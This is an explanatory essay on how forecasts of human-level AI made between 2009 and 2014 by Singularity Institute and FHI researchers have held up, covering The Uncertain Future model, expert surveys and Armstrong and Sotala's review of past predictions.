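# How forecasts about advanced AI from 2009–2014 held up in the deep-learning era

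## The forecasters, their papers and how to score them

Between 2009 and 2014 a small group of researchers wrote papers on when advanced AI would arrive, by what route, and how companies and governments would behave on the way. Most of them worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity in the San Francisco Bay Area, or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. Their main subject was human-level AI, meaning software that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the later name for much the same idea. Each forecaster defined human-level AI slightly differently, so every forecast needs to be read with its own definition.

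Part of their interest came from a possibility that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the resulting rapid growth in AI ability an "intelligence explosion".

### The two institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first stated purpose was to create a self-improving AI with benevolent goals. By 2009 it was running the annual Singularity Summit conference and a programme for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky had by then also started LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, and many of the fellows came from there.

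The institute was small. Karnofsky (2011), a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff that February and noted total expenses of around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000, while a few others, including Steve Rayhawk, got room, board and $1,500 a month. Salamon and Carl Shulman were responsible for getting the group's ideas into academic publications. Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's premises but told the staff that he saw few achievements he would call impressive. In *Fun fact of the day*, the institute counted five peer-reviewed publications of its own from 2000 to 2011.

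Many of the forecasts therefore appear in conference papers and working papers, some of them very short. Shulman, who had worked at a hedge fund and a law firm, wrote or co-wrote much of this material. His 2009 paper on arms control is about 1,800 words long, by the count in Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, so it has little room to defend its argument.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, who also endowed the Oxford school that housed it. Anders Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of its work was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central to its work more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential),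 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty declined to renew the remaining staff contracts.

On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name because another organisation, Singularity University, had bought the Summit, and the two names were easy to confuse. The change of direction that followed mattered more. MIRI's (2013) strategy for the year put mathematics first and limited "strategic research", its term for work on how technologies will develop and what to do about them, to a minority of the research budget. Shulman was the exception and was to spend nearly all of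 2013 on strategy. MIRI's reasons were that very few people could do such work well, that newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis, and that academics who did not share the underlying assumptions tended to ignore it. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since November 2011, oversaw the shift.

### What they were reacting against

Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, complained that the best-known futurists each told a single story. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave a timeline for AI without attaching probabilities to it. If a story has five independent steps that are each 80% likely, the whole story is only about 33% likely (0.8⁵). Yet added detail often makes a story feel more likely, and Rayhawk and colleagues cited Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments on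 this error. They were also wary of extrapolating historical curves, since the conditions that produced them may change.

One such extrapolation was especially influential in the field. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, called it the "hardware argument" and laid out its steps. Chips will steadily improve until processors as powerful as a human brain are cheap, perhaps by 2040. These processors will lead to human-level AI within 30 years, and that will lead to an intelligence explosion. He named the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and FHI's benefactor James Martin among those who held some version of the argument. The step from hardware to AI is weak, because a cheap processor is of no use to someone who does not know what program to run on it.

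Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, restated the argument with a gap of two decades and the conclusion that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. LessWrong's *Carl Shulman* page credits the paper with arguing for a high probability of human-level AI before 2060, but Shulman and Sandberg were reporting other people's conclusion in order to examine it. Fair scoring must separate a writer's own forecasts from those the writer quotes.

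### The papers in date order

- July 2009: Rayhawk and colleagues, *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, a conference paper introducing a web tool called The Uncertain Future.
- July 2009: Shulman, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, for the same conference.
- 2010: Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a Singularity Institute working paper.
- October 2010: Shulman and Sandberg, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, for a conference in Munich.
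- April 2011: Shulman and Armstrong (2011), an abstract on arms races and intelligence explosions.
- March 2012: Muehlhauser and Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, the preprint of a book chapter.
- 2012: Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, on the record of earlier predictions.
- 2012: Shulman and Bostrom, *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.
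- 2013: Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a MIRI technical report.
- 2013: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice*, an FHI technical report that reached a journal only in 2016.
- February 2014: Shulman and Bostrom, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, in *Global Policy*.
- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, the book that brought much of this thinking to a wide public.

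### AI research then, and how a language model is made now

Working AI systems in 2009 were specialists. Engineers built separate programs to play chess, filter spam and recognise speech, and none could do another's job. Neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths adjust to data, already had a long history. But only a minority of researchers worked on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. That changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a deep network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest and won by a wide margin. Speech recognisers and translation programs used software that estimated the likelihood of word sequences, but nobody had a general-purpose language model that could take an instruction in ordinary English and carry out a task its makers had not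 planned for.

To make such a model today, engineers start with a very large collection of text. They cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed it to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers inside. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a *p* of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program changes all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. The text includes arithmetic, computer code, arguments and translations, and to predict those well a network has to learn much of the skill that produced them.

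A network at this stage does little except continue text. If you ask it a question, it may produce five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on examples of people following instructions well. They then usually have the model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests.

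To turn the model into an agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program that runs in a loop. The model writes a command, for example to search the web or edit a file. The program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. The loop can run for many steps without a person intervening.

Training a model happens once and takes an enormous amount of computing, while running each copy of the finished model takes far less. An organisation that can train a model can therefore usually run a great many copies of it.

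### Units, and two routes to AI

Computing is measured in two units with nearly identical names. FLOP measures the total number of arithmetic operations, and FLOPS measures operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOPS for a million seconds (about twelve days) performs 10^21 FLOP.

Estimates of the brain's computing power are usually rates, in FLOPS, while a model's training compute is a total, in FLOP, so comparing them requires a length of time. Suppose, for illustration, that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOPS. Thirty years is a little under 10^9 seconds, so that brain would perform roughly 10^24 FLOP by the age of thirty. Someone who compared the 10^15 directly with a model's training total would be off by nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

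Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The papers of 2009–2014 use the name loosely for the exponential rise in computing power per dollar. A doubling every two years multiplies the power a dollar buys by 32 in ten years and by about 1,000 in twenty. Training compute also depends on how much a developer spends, which Moore's law doesn't cover.

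The forecasters distinguished two broad routes to human-level AI. In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a particular brain and simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for this in 2008, after an FHI workshop, and several later papers assume that it might work. De novo AI covers every route other than copying a particular brain. It includes language models, even though they learn from human writing and the design of neural networks draws partly on neuroscience.

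### Five verdicts

A forecast from 2010 can have one of several statuses by late 2026. The examples below use an imaginary town planner writing in 2010, when the town was about to build a bridge beside its ferry.

| Verdict | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | Events matched the claim | The planner expected 10,000 cars a day on the bridge by 2020, and the count that year was 10,400. |
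| Missed | Events contradicted the claim | The planner expected the ferry to close by 2018, and it still runs. |
| Open | The date has not arrived | The planner expects the bridge to need replacing by 2060. |
| Untested | The claim had a condition that never occurred | The planner wrote that a toll would halve the traffic, and the council never charged one. |
| Replaced | People no longer ask the question in that form | The planner forecast how many ferry berths the town would need, and the town now plans in road lanes. |

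A single paper can earn several of these at once, since its premises and its conclusion may fare differently.

A single event can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. Suppose one forecaster in 2010 gave an invention a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and another gave it 60%. If the invention arrives by then, the first forecaster was not strictly wrong, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But the outcome favours the second forecaster by 6 to 1, because the second gave it six times the probability that the first did. If the invention doesn't arrive, the outcome favours the first forecaster by 2.25 to 1, because the first gave it a 90% chance and the second gave it 40%.

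The usual way to score probabilistic forecasts is to collect many of them and check whether the events rated at 10% happened about a tenth of the time. Weather forecasters can do this within a year. The method mostly doesn't work for human-level AI, because it arrives at most once and even a hundred people's dates for it concern the same event. The assumptions behind a forecast are easier to check. If a model derives its date from a rate of progress in chips, anyone can compare that rate with the record, even before the date arrives.

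A conditional forecast, of the form "if A happens, B will follow", can be scored only if A happens. A good part of the 2009–2014 work is conditional in this way, often assuming that brain emulation comes first. That has not happened, so those forecasts cannot yet be marked right or wrong, though the condition could still be met. Meanwhile, a reader can check their reasoning for faulty steps or look for a similar case where the same mechanism should operate. For example, an argument about employers copying a skilled emulation may apply in part to companies running thousands of copies of one language model.

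## The Uncertain Future: a 2009 model of when AI would arrive

The Uncertain Future was a questionnaire that ran in a web browser. Visitors answered questions about chips, brain science, research budgets, nuclear war and human enhancement, and the program calculated what their answers implied about when human-level AI would arrive. Rayhawk and colleagues presented it in July 2009 as a remedy for futurism built around a single story. They intended it to produce forecasts from experts' impressions and to show visitors what their own beliefs implied.

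Users answered nearly every question with a probability distribution, which they set by dragging a curve on a graph. Someone who thought that Moore's law would most likely end in 2020 therefore also had to decide how likely 2015 and 2040 were. Rayhawk and colleagues noticed that many users ended up giving less than half of their total probability to the scenario they had thought of as the main one. The builders listed quotations from experts beside the questions. Many of the quotations had a button that loaded a matching curve, so a user who knew nothing about a subject could adopt an expert's view.

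The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* describes the order of the questions. Users first judged whether human-level AI was possible at all. They then estimated how long it would take if nothing dramatic intervened, and finally adjusted for catastrophes and for ways to make researchers smarter. The model only covered years up to 2070.

### Bayes nets

Rayhawk and colleagues built the tool on a continuous-time Bayes net. An ordinary Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows between them. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the probabilities for the second depend on the value of the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance of snow, and that a train has a 60% chance of running late in snow and a 10% chance otherwise. The chance of a late train is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15%. For a net of any size, the probability of a complete set of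 values is a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A quantity's "parents" are its direct causes, the quantities with arrows pointing into it. A modeller can consider each quantity alongside its parents and calculate the rest. In the continuous-time version, quantities can change at any moment, and their parents affect how fast they change. For example, the yearly chance that someone builds AI might rise once a drug has made researchers cleverer.

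The builders decided which variables depended on which, and users could choose only the numbers. The network had few of these dependencies, and most of the calculation consisted of multiplying independent probabilities.

### Copying the brain

The most detailed part of the model concerned "neuromorphic AI". The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines this as a software model of the human brain with enough detail to reproduce general intelligence. It is close to whole brain emulation, but users could assume whatever level of detail they found plausible, and the software didn't have to reproduce one particular person's behaviour. *A5 Math*, one of the technical notes that accompanied the tool, gives the formula:

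P(neuromorphic AI by year t) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough brain knowledge by t)

If a user's answers for 2033 came to 90%, 50% and 40%, the result would be 18%.

On whether AI is possible, the builders interpreted a remark by the physicist Stephen Hawking as a probability of 90% and the philosopher John Searle's view as 5%. The Searle figure looks like a mistake. Searle argued that running a program is not sufficient for thinking, but the tool's definition of human-level AI requires only the ability to solve problems, take initiative and achieve goals, and explicitly excludes consciousness as a requirement. Someone could therefore accept Searle's argument and still answer 90%.

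The hardware term combined three answers: how much computing a dollar buys, how much money the best-funded project has, and how much computing a brain model needs. A project has enough hardware when

computing power per dollar > computing power needed ÷ money available.

One button set the computing power needed to Kurzweil's figure of about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, and another set it to 2 × 10^19, from a 1998 paper by Bostrom. With a $10 million budget, these figures require about 3 × 10^7 and 2 × 10^12 operations per second per dollar. Bostrom's figure is some 63,000 times higher, or nearly 16 doublings. At the pace quoted in the tool, one doubling every eighteen months, switching from Kurzweil's figure to Bostrom's delayed the hardware date by about 24 years.

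The model's forecast also depended on funding. *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI projects?* suggests computer budgets of about $1 million for a project that most funders ignore, $10 million for one like the existing Blue Brain project, $30 million from a rich enthusiast, and $500 million for something on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The gap between the lowest and highest equals about 13 years of Moore's law at the same pace. Each user's budget, though uncertain, stayed the same in every year of the simulation, so the model could not represent a field whose early successes attract more money, which pays for larger machines and further successes.

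The last term was the date when scientists would know enough about the brain. The curves the builders offered included one centred on 2018 for the neuroscientist Henry Markram and one centred on 2029 for Kurzweil. Nobody had simulated a working human brain by 2018, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* still discusses what it would cost to scan one.

The Uncertain Future concedes that hardware and knowledge are not independent. A brain model that had to include every neuron would need both more computing and better scans than a coarse copy, so the level of detail required affects both conditions. If a user gives each condition a 50% chance of being met by some date, multiplying gives 25%, but the right answer could be as high as 50% if the same unknown fact decides both.

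### One guess for every other kind of AI

For "non-neuromorphic AI", which meant human-level AI by any other route, users skipped the questions about hardware, money and knowledge and simply drew a curve over the date. *A6 Math* then combines the two routes as independent events:

P(any AI) = P(neuromorphic) + P(non-neuromorphic) − P(neuromorphic) × P(non-neuromorphic)

The subtraction avoids double-counting futures in which both exist. With 18% for the brain-copying route and 34% for the other, the combined probability is about 46%.

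If a user put the chance that AI is possible at 5%, the model cut the neuromorphic curve to a twentieth of its height but left the other curve unchanged, even though neither route works if no program can be intelligent. The same user could have chosen one of Moravec's curves on the next screen and ended up with a probability of AI above 70% by 2026.

### Catastrophes and cleverer researchers

Users next gave yearly rates for nuclear war and for other disasters severe enough to halt science. One of the quotations mentioned Cold War models that used 1% to 5% a year for nuclear war. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in sixty years is about 45% (1 − e^(−0.6)), and at 5% it is about 95%.

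Few users would be sure of the rate, so *A8 Math* treats the world's "disaster-proneness" as unknown and averages the results over its possible values. Someone who thinks annual rates of 0.1% and 5% are equally likely should put the probability of a disaster within sixty years at about 50%. Using the average rate of 2.55% instead would give 78%.

In the model, human enhancement through embryo selection or other methods could speed up AI research and bring the user's AI dates forward. The Uncertain Future's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* describes a range of possible speed-up factors. If research ran at double speed from 2040, for instance, the model would by 2050 have reached the probability that the user originally gave for 2060. The builders admitted it was inconsistent that smarter people accelerated AI research but not dangerous technologies or enhancement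 itself.

The last graph combined AI and catastrophe into a single curve showing the chance of a "civilization-scale disruption" of either kind (*How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*). One user who posted results online got a 70% chance of neuromorphic AI by 2070, 90% for AI of any kind and 48% for a catastrophe. The user doubted these numbers, partly because the enhancement question seemed not to allow for the view that designer babies might make research worse.

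### Reading the experts' curves

Each button for non-neuromorphic AI loaded a mean and a standard deviation. Bostrom's were 2.0 and 0.2. These numbers describe a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. The builders chose this shape because multiplying many independent factors tends to produce it, and because it suits uncertainty that spans orders of magnitude. A log-normal distribution gives no probability to dates before its zero point, which *A6 Math* sets at 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began.

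The numbers are therefore base-10 logarithms of years since 1950. The mean of Kurzweil's brain-knowledge curve, 1.8976, is consistent with this. It corresponds to 79 years after 1950, or 2029, which is the year in the quotation beside the curve.

To find the probability of AI by some year t, take the logarithm of t − 1950, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The result says how far t lies from the centre of the bell curve, and a standard table converts it into a probability. Bostrom's mean of 2.0 is 100 years, so his curve centres on 2050. For 2033:

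- 2033 − 1950 = 83 years, and log₁₀ 83 ≈ 1.919
- (1.919 − 2.0) ÷ 0.2 ≈ −0.40
- A bell curve has about 34% of its area below −0.40.

The same steps give 28% by 2026. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50% but thought the possibility should be taken seriously, so 34% is a fair reading of his view.

| Expert | Mean, standard deviation | Centre | Middle 68% of the curve | Probability by 2026 |
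|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998, on hardware) | 1.845, 0.05 | 2020 | 2012–2029 | 76% |
| Bostrom (1998) | 2.0, 0.2 | 2050 | 2013–2108 | 28% |
| Jeff Hawkins (2004) | 2.0, 0.1 | 2050 | 2029–2076 | 12% |
| Moravec (on robots before 2050) | 1.954, 0.05 | 2040 | 2030–2051 | 7% |
| John McCarthy (2002) | 2.30, 0.2 | 2150 | 2076–2266 | 1.8% |
| Douglas Hofstadter (2008) | 2.17, 0.1 | 2098 | 2067–2136 | 0.2% |

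The same arithmetic produces the table's dates and probabilities from the numbers loaded into the model. The model's builders supplied those numbers and captioned each curve as their own interpretation, and some of the interpretations are strained.

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had said, "Maybe we'll have it in five years, maybe it will take 500 years". The curve under his name gives only about a 0.3% probability of AI within five years of that remark. Hawkins, an engineer who wrote a book on how the neocortex works, is included because he thought AI based on the brain's general principles would come before a painstaking copy of the brain. The claim listed for him contains no date, so the builders must have taken 2050 from elsewhere. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had said he was glad AI was still a very long way off, and from this the builders derived a curve centred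 on 2098.

Moravec appears twice in the model, with centres twenty years apart. The later one comes from his prediction of fully intelligent robots before 2050, though the code mistakenly labels its button as McCarthy's. The earlier one comes from his estimate that a brain performs about 10^14 operations per second. The model's builders commented on this estimate that existing supercomputers could already simulate a brain "if we had the necessary knowledge". They entered this conditional claim about hardware as a 76% chance of AI by 2026.

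Bostrom's curve has a different fault. Read as a plain log-normal, it puts about 13% of its probability before 2009, when human-level AI did not exist. Removing that part and scaling the rest up to 100% lowers his figures to 17% by 2026 and 25% by 2033. The problem comes from combining a wide standard deviation with a 1950 starting point, and a user who borrowed the curve would have had to know the mathematics to notice it.

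### How the curves score

The score depends on what counts as human-level AI. The Uncertain Future defines it as software that can pursue complex goals, communicate, plan, create, remember and take initiative at a human level of competence, though it may be better than people at some things and worse at others. This is a looser standard than matching people at nearly all cognitive work. By late 2026 the best language-model agents could do many of the things on the list, but people disagreed about whether they were good enough at all of them.

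If nothing yet qualifies as AI in the model's sense, Moravec's hardware curve did poorly. It gave a 24% probability that AI would not arrive by 2026, while Bostrom's gave 72%, so the outcome favours Bostrom's by 3 to 1. The same outcome favours McCarthy's curve over Bostrom's by only about 1.4 to 1. If current agents do qualify, the outcome favours Bostrom's curve over McCarthy's by about 15 to 1, and Hofstadter's does worst of all. The wide curve centred on 2050 holds up reasonably well in either case, and under the stricter definition most of the others have not been ruled out.

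### Where language models fit

"The Uncertain Future" doesn't quite have a sensible place for language models in its breakdown of the problem. Nobody could have expected it to mention them by name in 2009, but a good breakdown should still accommodate them.

The FAQ describes non-neuromorphic AI as the product of a theory of intelligence, designed without copying the brain's architecture. The question was a little broader and allowed for reverse-engineering the brain "at some broad level". Language models have to go in this category, because nobody makes them by copying a brain in detail. But their developers don't have a worked-out theory of intelligence, since the models acquire their skills through training. In this respect the developers are closer to the FAQ's programmers of neuromorphic AI, who would not need to understand in detail how their program worked. The forecasting model's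 builders acknowledged "grey areas" between the two categories, but they expected the successful approach to belong mostly to one or the other.

The Uncertain Future has a more serious flaw, which is that it applied two of the most important inputs, hardware and money, only to brain copying. A user could move the end of Moore's law from 2015 to the next century, or raise the research budget from $1 million to $500 million, without changing the non-neuromorphic curve. Yet progress in language models, which are non-neuromorphic, has depended heavily on cheaper computing and larger budgets, and companies have spent billions of dollars on the computers that train them.

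Even with the connection made, the hardware question would need rewriting. It covered only the computing power needed to run a brain model, which is most of the computing a copied brain needs because its learning is already done. For a language model, a forecaster also needs the training compute, and would want to know how much text or other data exists to train on and how quickly better methods reduce the computing required. The Uncertain Future had no questions about these.

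"The Uncertain Future" also left out partial success. In its model, smarter people could speed up research, but programs below human level could not, as they now do when engineers use language models to write code. So far, no nuclear war has halted science and no genetic or medical treatment has produced a generation of faster researchers, so the questions about catastrophe and enhancement have made no difference to the outcome. That doesn't make those questions foolish, since a war with a 1% chance each year has about an 84% chance of not happening in seventeen years.

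The advice to use probabilities and look for the source of a disagreement has held up better than the model's specific questions. Two people who gave different dates for neuromorphic AI could trace the difference to brain complexity, budgets or chips and argue about that, but for the route that AI developers actually took, they could only compare guesses.

### What became of the tool

Seven people, including Rayhawk and Salamon, built most of the *Uncertain Future* software at the Singularity Institute in the summer of 2008, according to the notes that accompany its code. The institute announced the release on 12 December 2009. Rayhawk and colleagues hoped to follow it with a larger platform where many people could add and revise parts of a shared model.

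The software was a Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, and browsers later stopped supporting applets. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the public copy of the code to 27 April 2012 and its last change to 29 April. The larger platform never appeared there.

Other researchers returned to some of the questions separately. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for example, wanted better evidence on how much computing power it would take to match a brain. The tool's two sample figures for this quantity had differed by a factor of 63,000. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* drew on more than 30 experts and four methods of estimation.

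## Dates given for human-level AI from 2009 to 2014

Visitors to The Uncertain Future worked out a date from separate estimates, while other forecasters asked AI researchers for a date directly. They usually asked for the years by which the respondent saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that human-level AI would exist. The 50% year is the respondent's best guess, and a wider gap between the 10% and 90% years means the respondent is less sure.

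### What researchers told the surveys

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC for people trying to build AGI, and reported the results in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). According to *AGI-09 Survey* by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, eleven respondents were academics, including six PhD students, and one was a patent attorney, but all except four said they were doing AI research.

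The dates were for a program that could pass a Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person. When some respondents asked which version was meant, Goertzel and colleagues told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

Respondents moved their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion in funding (a typo made it $1 billion on some forms). A strong majority also expected "integrative" designs, which combine several techniques, to contribute more than any single technique. Neither answer fits the history of language models very well, because their developers have spent heavily on scaling up what is largely a single technique.

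Sandberg and Bostrom ran a similar survey at FHI's conference in January 2011. Of the 35 people who answered, five doubted to varying degrees that human-level AI would ever exist. The published medians cover only the other 30, as Muehlhauser noted in a 2013 post for MIRI, *When Will AI Be Created?* If those five were counted as later than every date given, the median would be the 18th of 35 answers instead of falling between the 15th and 16th of 30, so the published median of 2050 may be slightly early.

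Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how likely Watson, an IBM program, was to beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won a few weeks later. In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), described this as fairly mild confidence. He found no real differences between the answers of philosophers, AI researchers and other academics, and he warned that the group was too small and self-selected to prove much.

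Alexander Kruel began emailing experts individually in 2011. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) lists 37 interviewees and 20 full sets of dates, while Muehlhauser counted 19. Kruel usually asked about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, though it could be better at some of these than others. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies.

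| Forecast | Who answered | What had to arrive | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 survey, 2009 | 21 conference attendees | A program that passes a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence survey, 2011 | 30 of 35 conference attendees | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | About 20 experts | AI about as good as people, perhaps unevenly, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
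| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | A machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Shane Legg, answering Kruel | One AI researcher | Human-level machine intelligence | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |

All the dates except Legg's are medians, so the 10% and 90% figures in the same row may come from different people. Legg, Kruel's respondents and the Winter Intelligence respondents were told to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

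Muehlhauser thought most of the surveys he reviewed had sampled too many enthusiasts, and the answers Kruel collected by email support this view. AI Impacts classed ten of Kruel's respondents as AGI researchers and thirteen as other AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date is 2031 for the AGI researchers and 2062 for the others, so the "expert" forecast can differ by 31 years depending on which group is counted as experts.

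### What the Singularity Institute's staff said

The institute's own staff gave vaguer dates than the people who answered these surveys. In a 2009 online conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Yudkowsky said it seemed pretty obvious that people would build an AI smart enough to improve itself within one to ten decades, or between 2019 and 2109. He expected it to then far surpass human intelligence. Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allowed such an AI but thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate.

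Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that anyone with a gut feeling about when AI would arrive was probably wrong. In his 2013 post, Muehlhauser argued that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away.

Under the rule, the probability of AI should be below 70% by 2043 and above 30% by 2113. Muehlhauser thought this narrowed his expectations considerably, but it allows a 50% date of either 2035 or 2150. It excludes Legg's forecast, because a straight line between his 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050 gives about 77% by 2043. It also excludes Aaronson's estimate of a few thousand years, which puts the probability by 2113 too low.

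Muehlhauser did find one survey that had held up. In a 1973 paper, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll that asked computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. The most common answer was "More than 50 years". Muehlhauser pointed out that this answer would be right if AI at that level did not arrive by 2023. That date has passed, and most people think the answer was right. But it was easy to get right, because it covered everything from 51 years to never.

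### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined forecasts of human-level AI going back to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year by which the predictor thought the chance was 50% if they gave one. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, since thirty years could be the predictor's best guess or an outer limit.

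Armstrong and Sotala examined 62 predictions by experts and 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, which accounted for 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI followed much the same pattern.

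They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but the evidence didn't support it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave dates within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between predictors' ages and how many years they expected to wait for AI (r = −0.017).

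Armstrong and Sotala had already argued that experts usually do badly at tasks like predicting when AI will arrive. Experts become good at judgements that they make repeatedly, on stable problems, with quick feedback, but people who make these predictions get no feedback until AI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", or steady work, from "insight". A project manager can often estimate how long a known job will take, but nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who expects steady work to produce AI must therefore first show that it doesn't need this kind of insight.

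Armstrong and Sotala's strongest evidence is the disagreement among experts. If the experts' dates lie fifty years apart, most of them must be badly wrong, whenever AI arrives. Experts and non-experts also placed AI similarly far ahead, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't measure their accuracy. Two people could each forecast rain on a third of the days in a month, and one could still be much better at picking the days. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that the experts could be more accurate than the non-experts.

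The comparison with failed predictions has a similar weakness. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already come, and most of the 15 failed predictions were decades old. Their resemblance to newer predictions is a reason for suspicion, but "twenty years away" can eventually be correct even if it is always a lazy answer. It was wrong in 1980, but in 2010 it meant 2030, which is close to the date the head of a leading AI company now gives.

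AI Impacts also found problems in the data. Some entries were duplicates, some were summaries of whole surveys, and some were not about general AI. After removing these and adding a few others, it had 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, but among predictions made since 2000, AGI researchers had a median of 2033 and other AI researchers a median of 2051. Armstrong and Sotala had written that no category of predictor stood out, but AGI researchers did stand out for their earlier dates. Nobody could yet say whether they were better predictors.

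Other evidence suggests that how a forecast is made matters more than the forecaster's profession. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. It happened in 1997. One participant named that year, 13 named earlier ones, 28 named later ones and one said never. Muehlhauser noted that Kurzweil came very close in 1990 by simply extending the trend in chess programs' performance. Researchers can also learn from their mistakes on narrower tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that AI managed to group unfamiliar objects into classes in 2021, which had been forecast as 50% likely by 2025.

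Armstrong and Sotala were therefore right to tell people to put much less confidence in experts' unaided hunches. They were less pessimistic about explicit models and encouraged forecasters to break the problem down and make predictions that could prove wrong early. Legg had done some of this.

### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, reviewed his predictions on his blog at the end of each year. His post for 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, started from a graph of the fastest computers' speeds over fifty years. He expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036, as Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* reported that December. In 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened.

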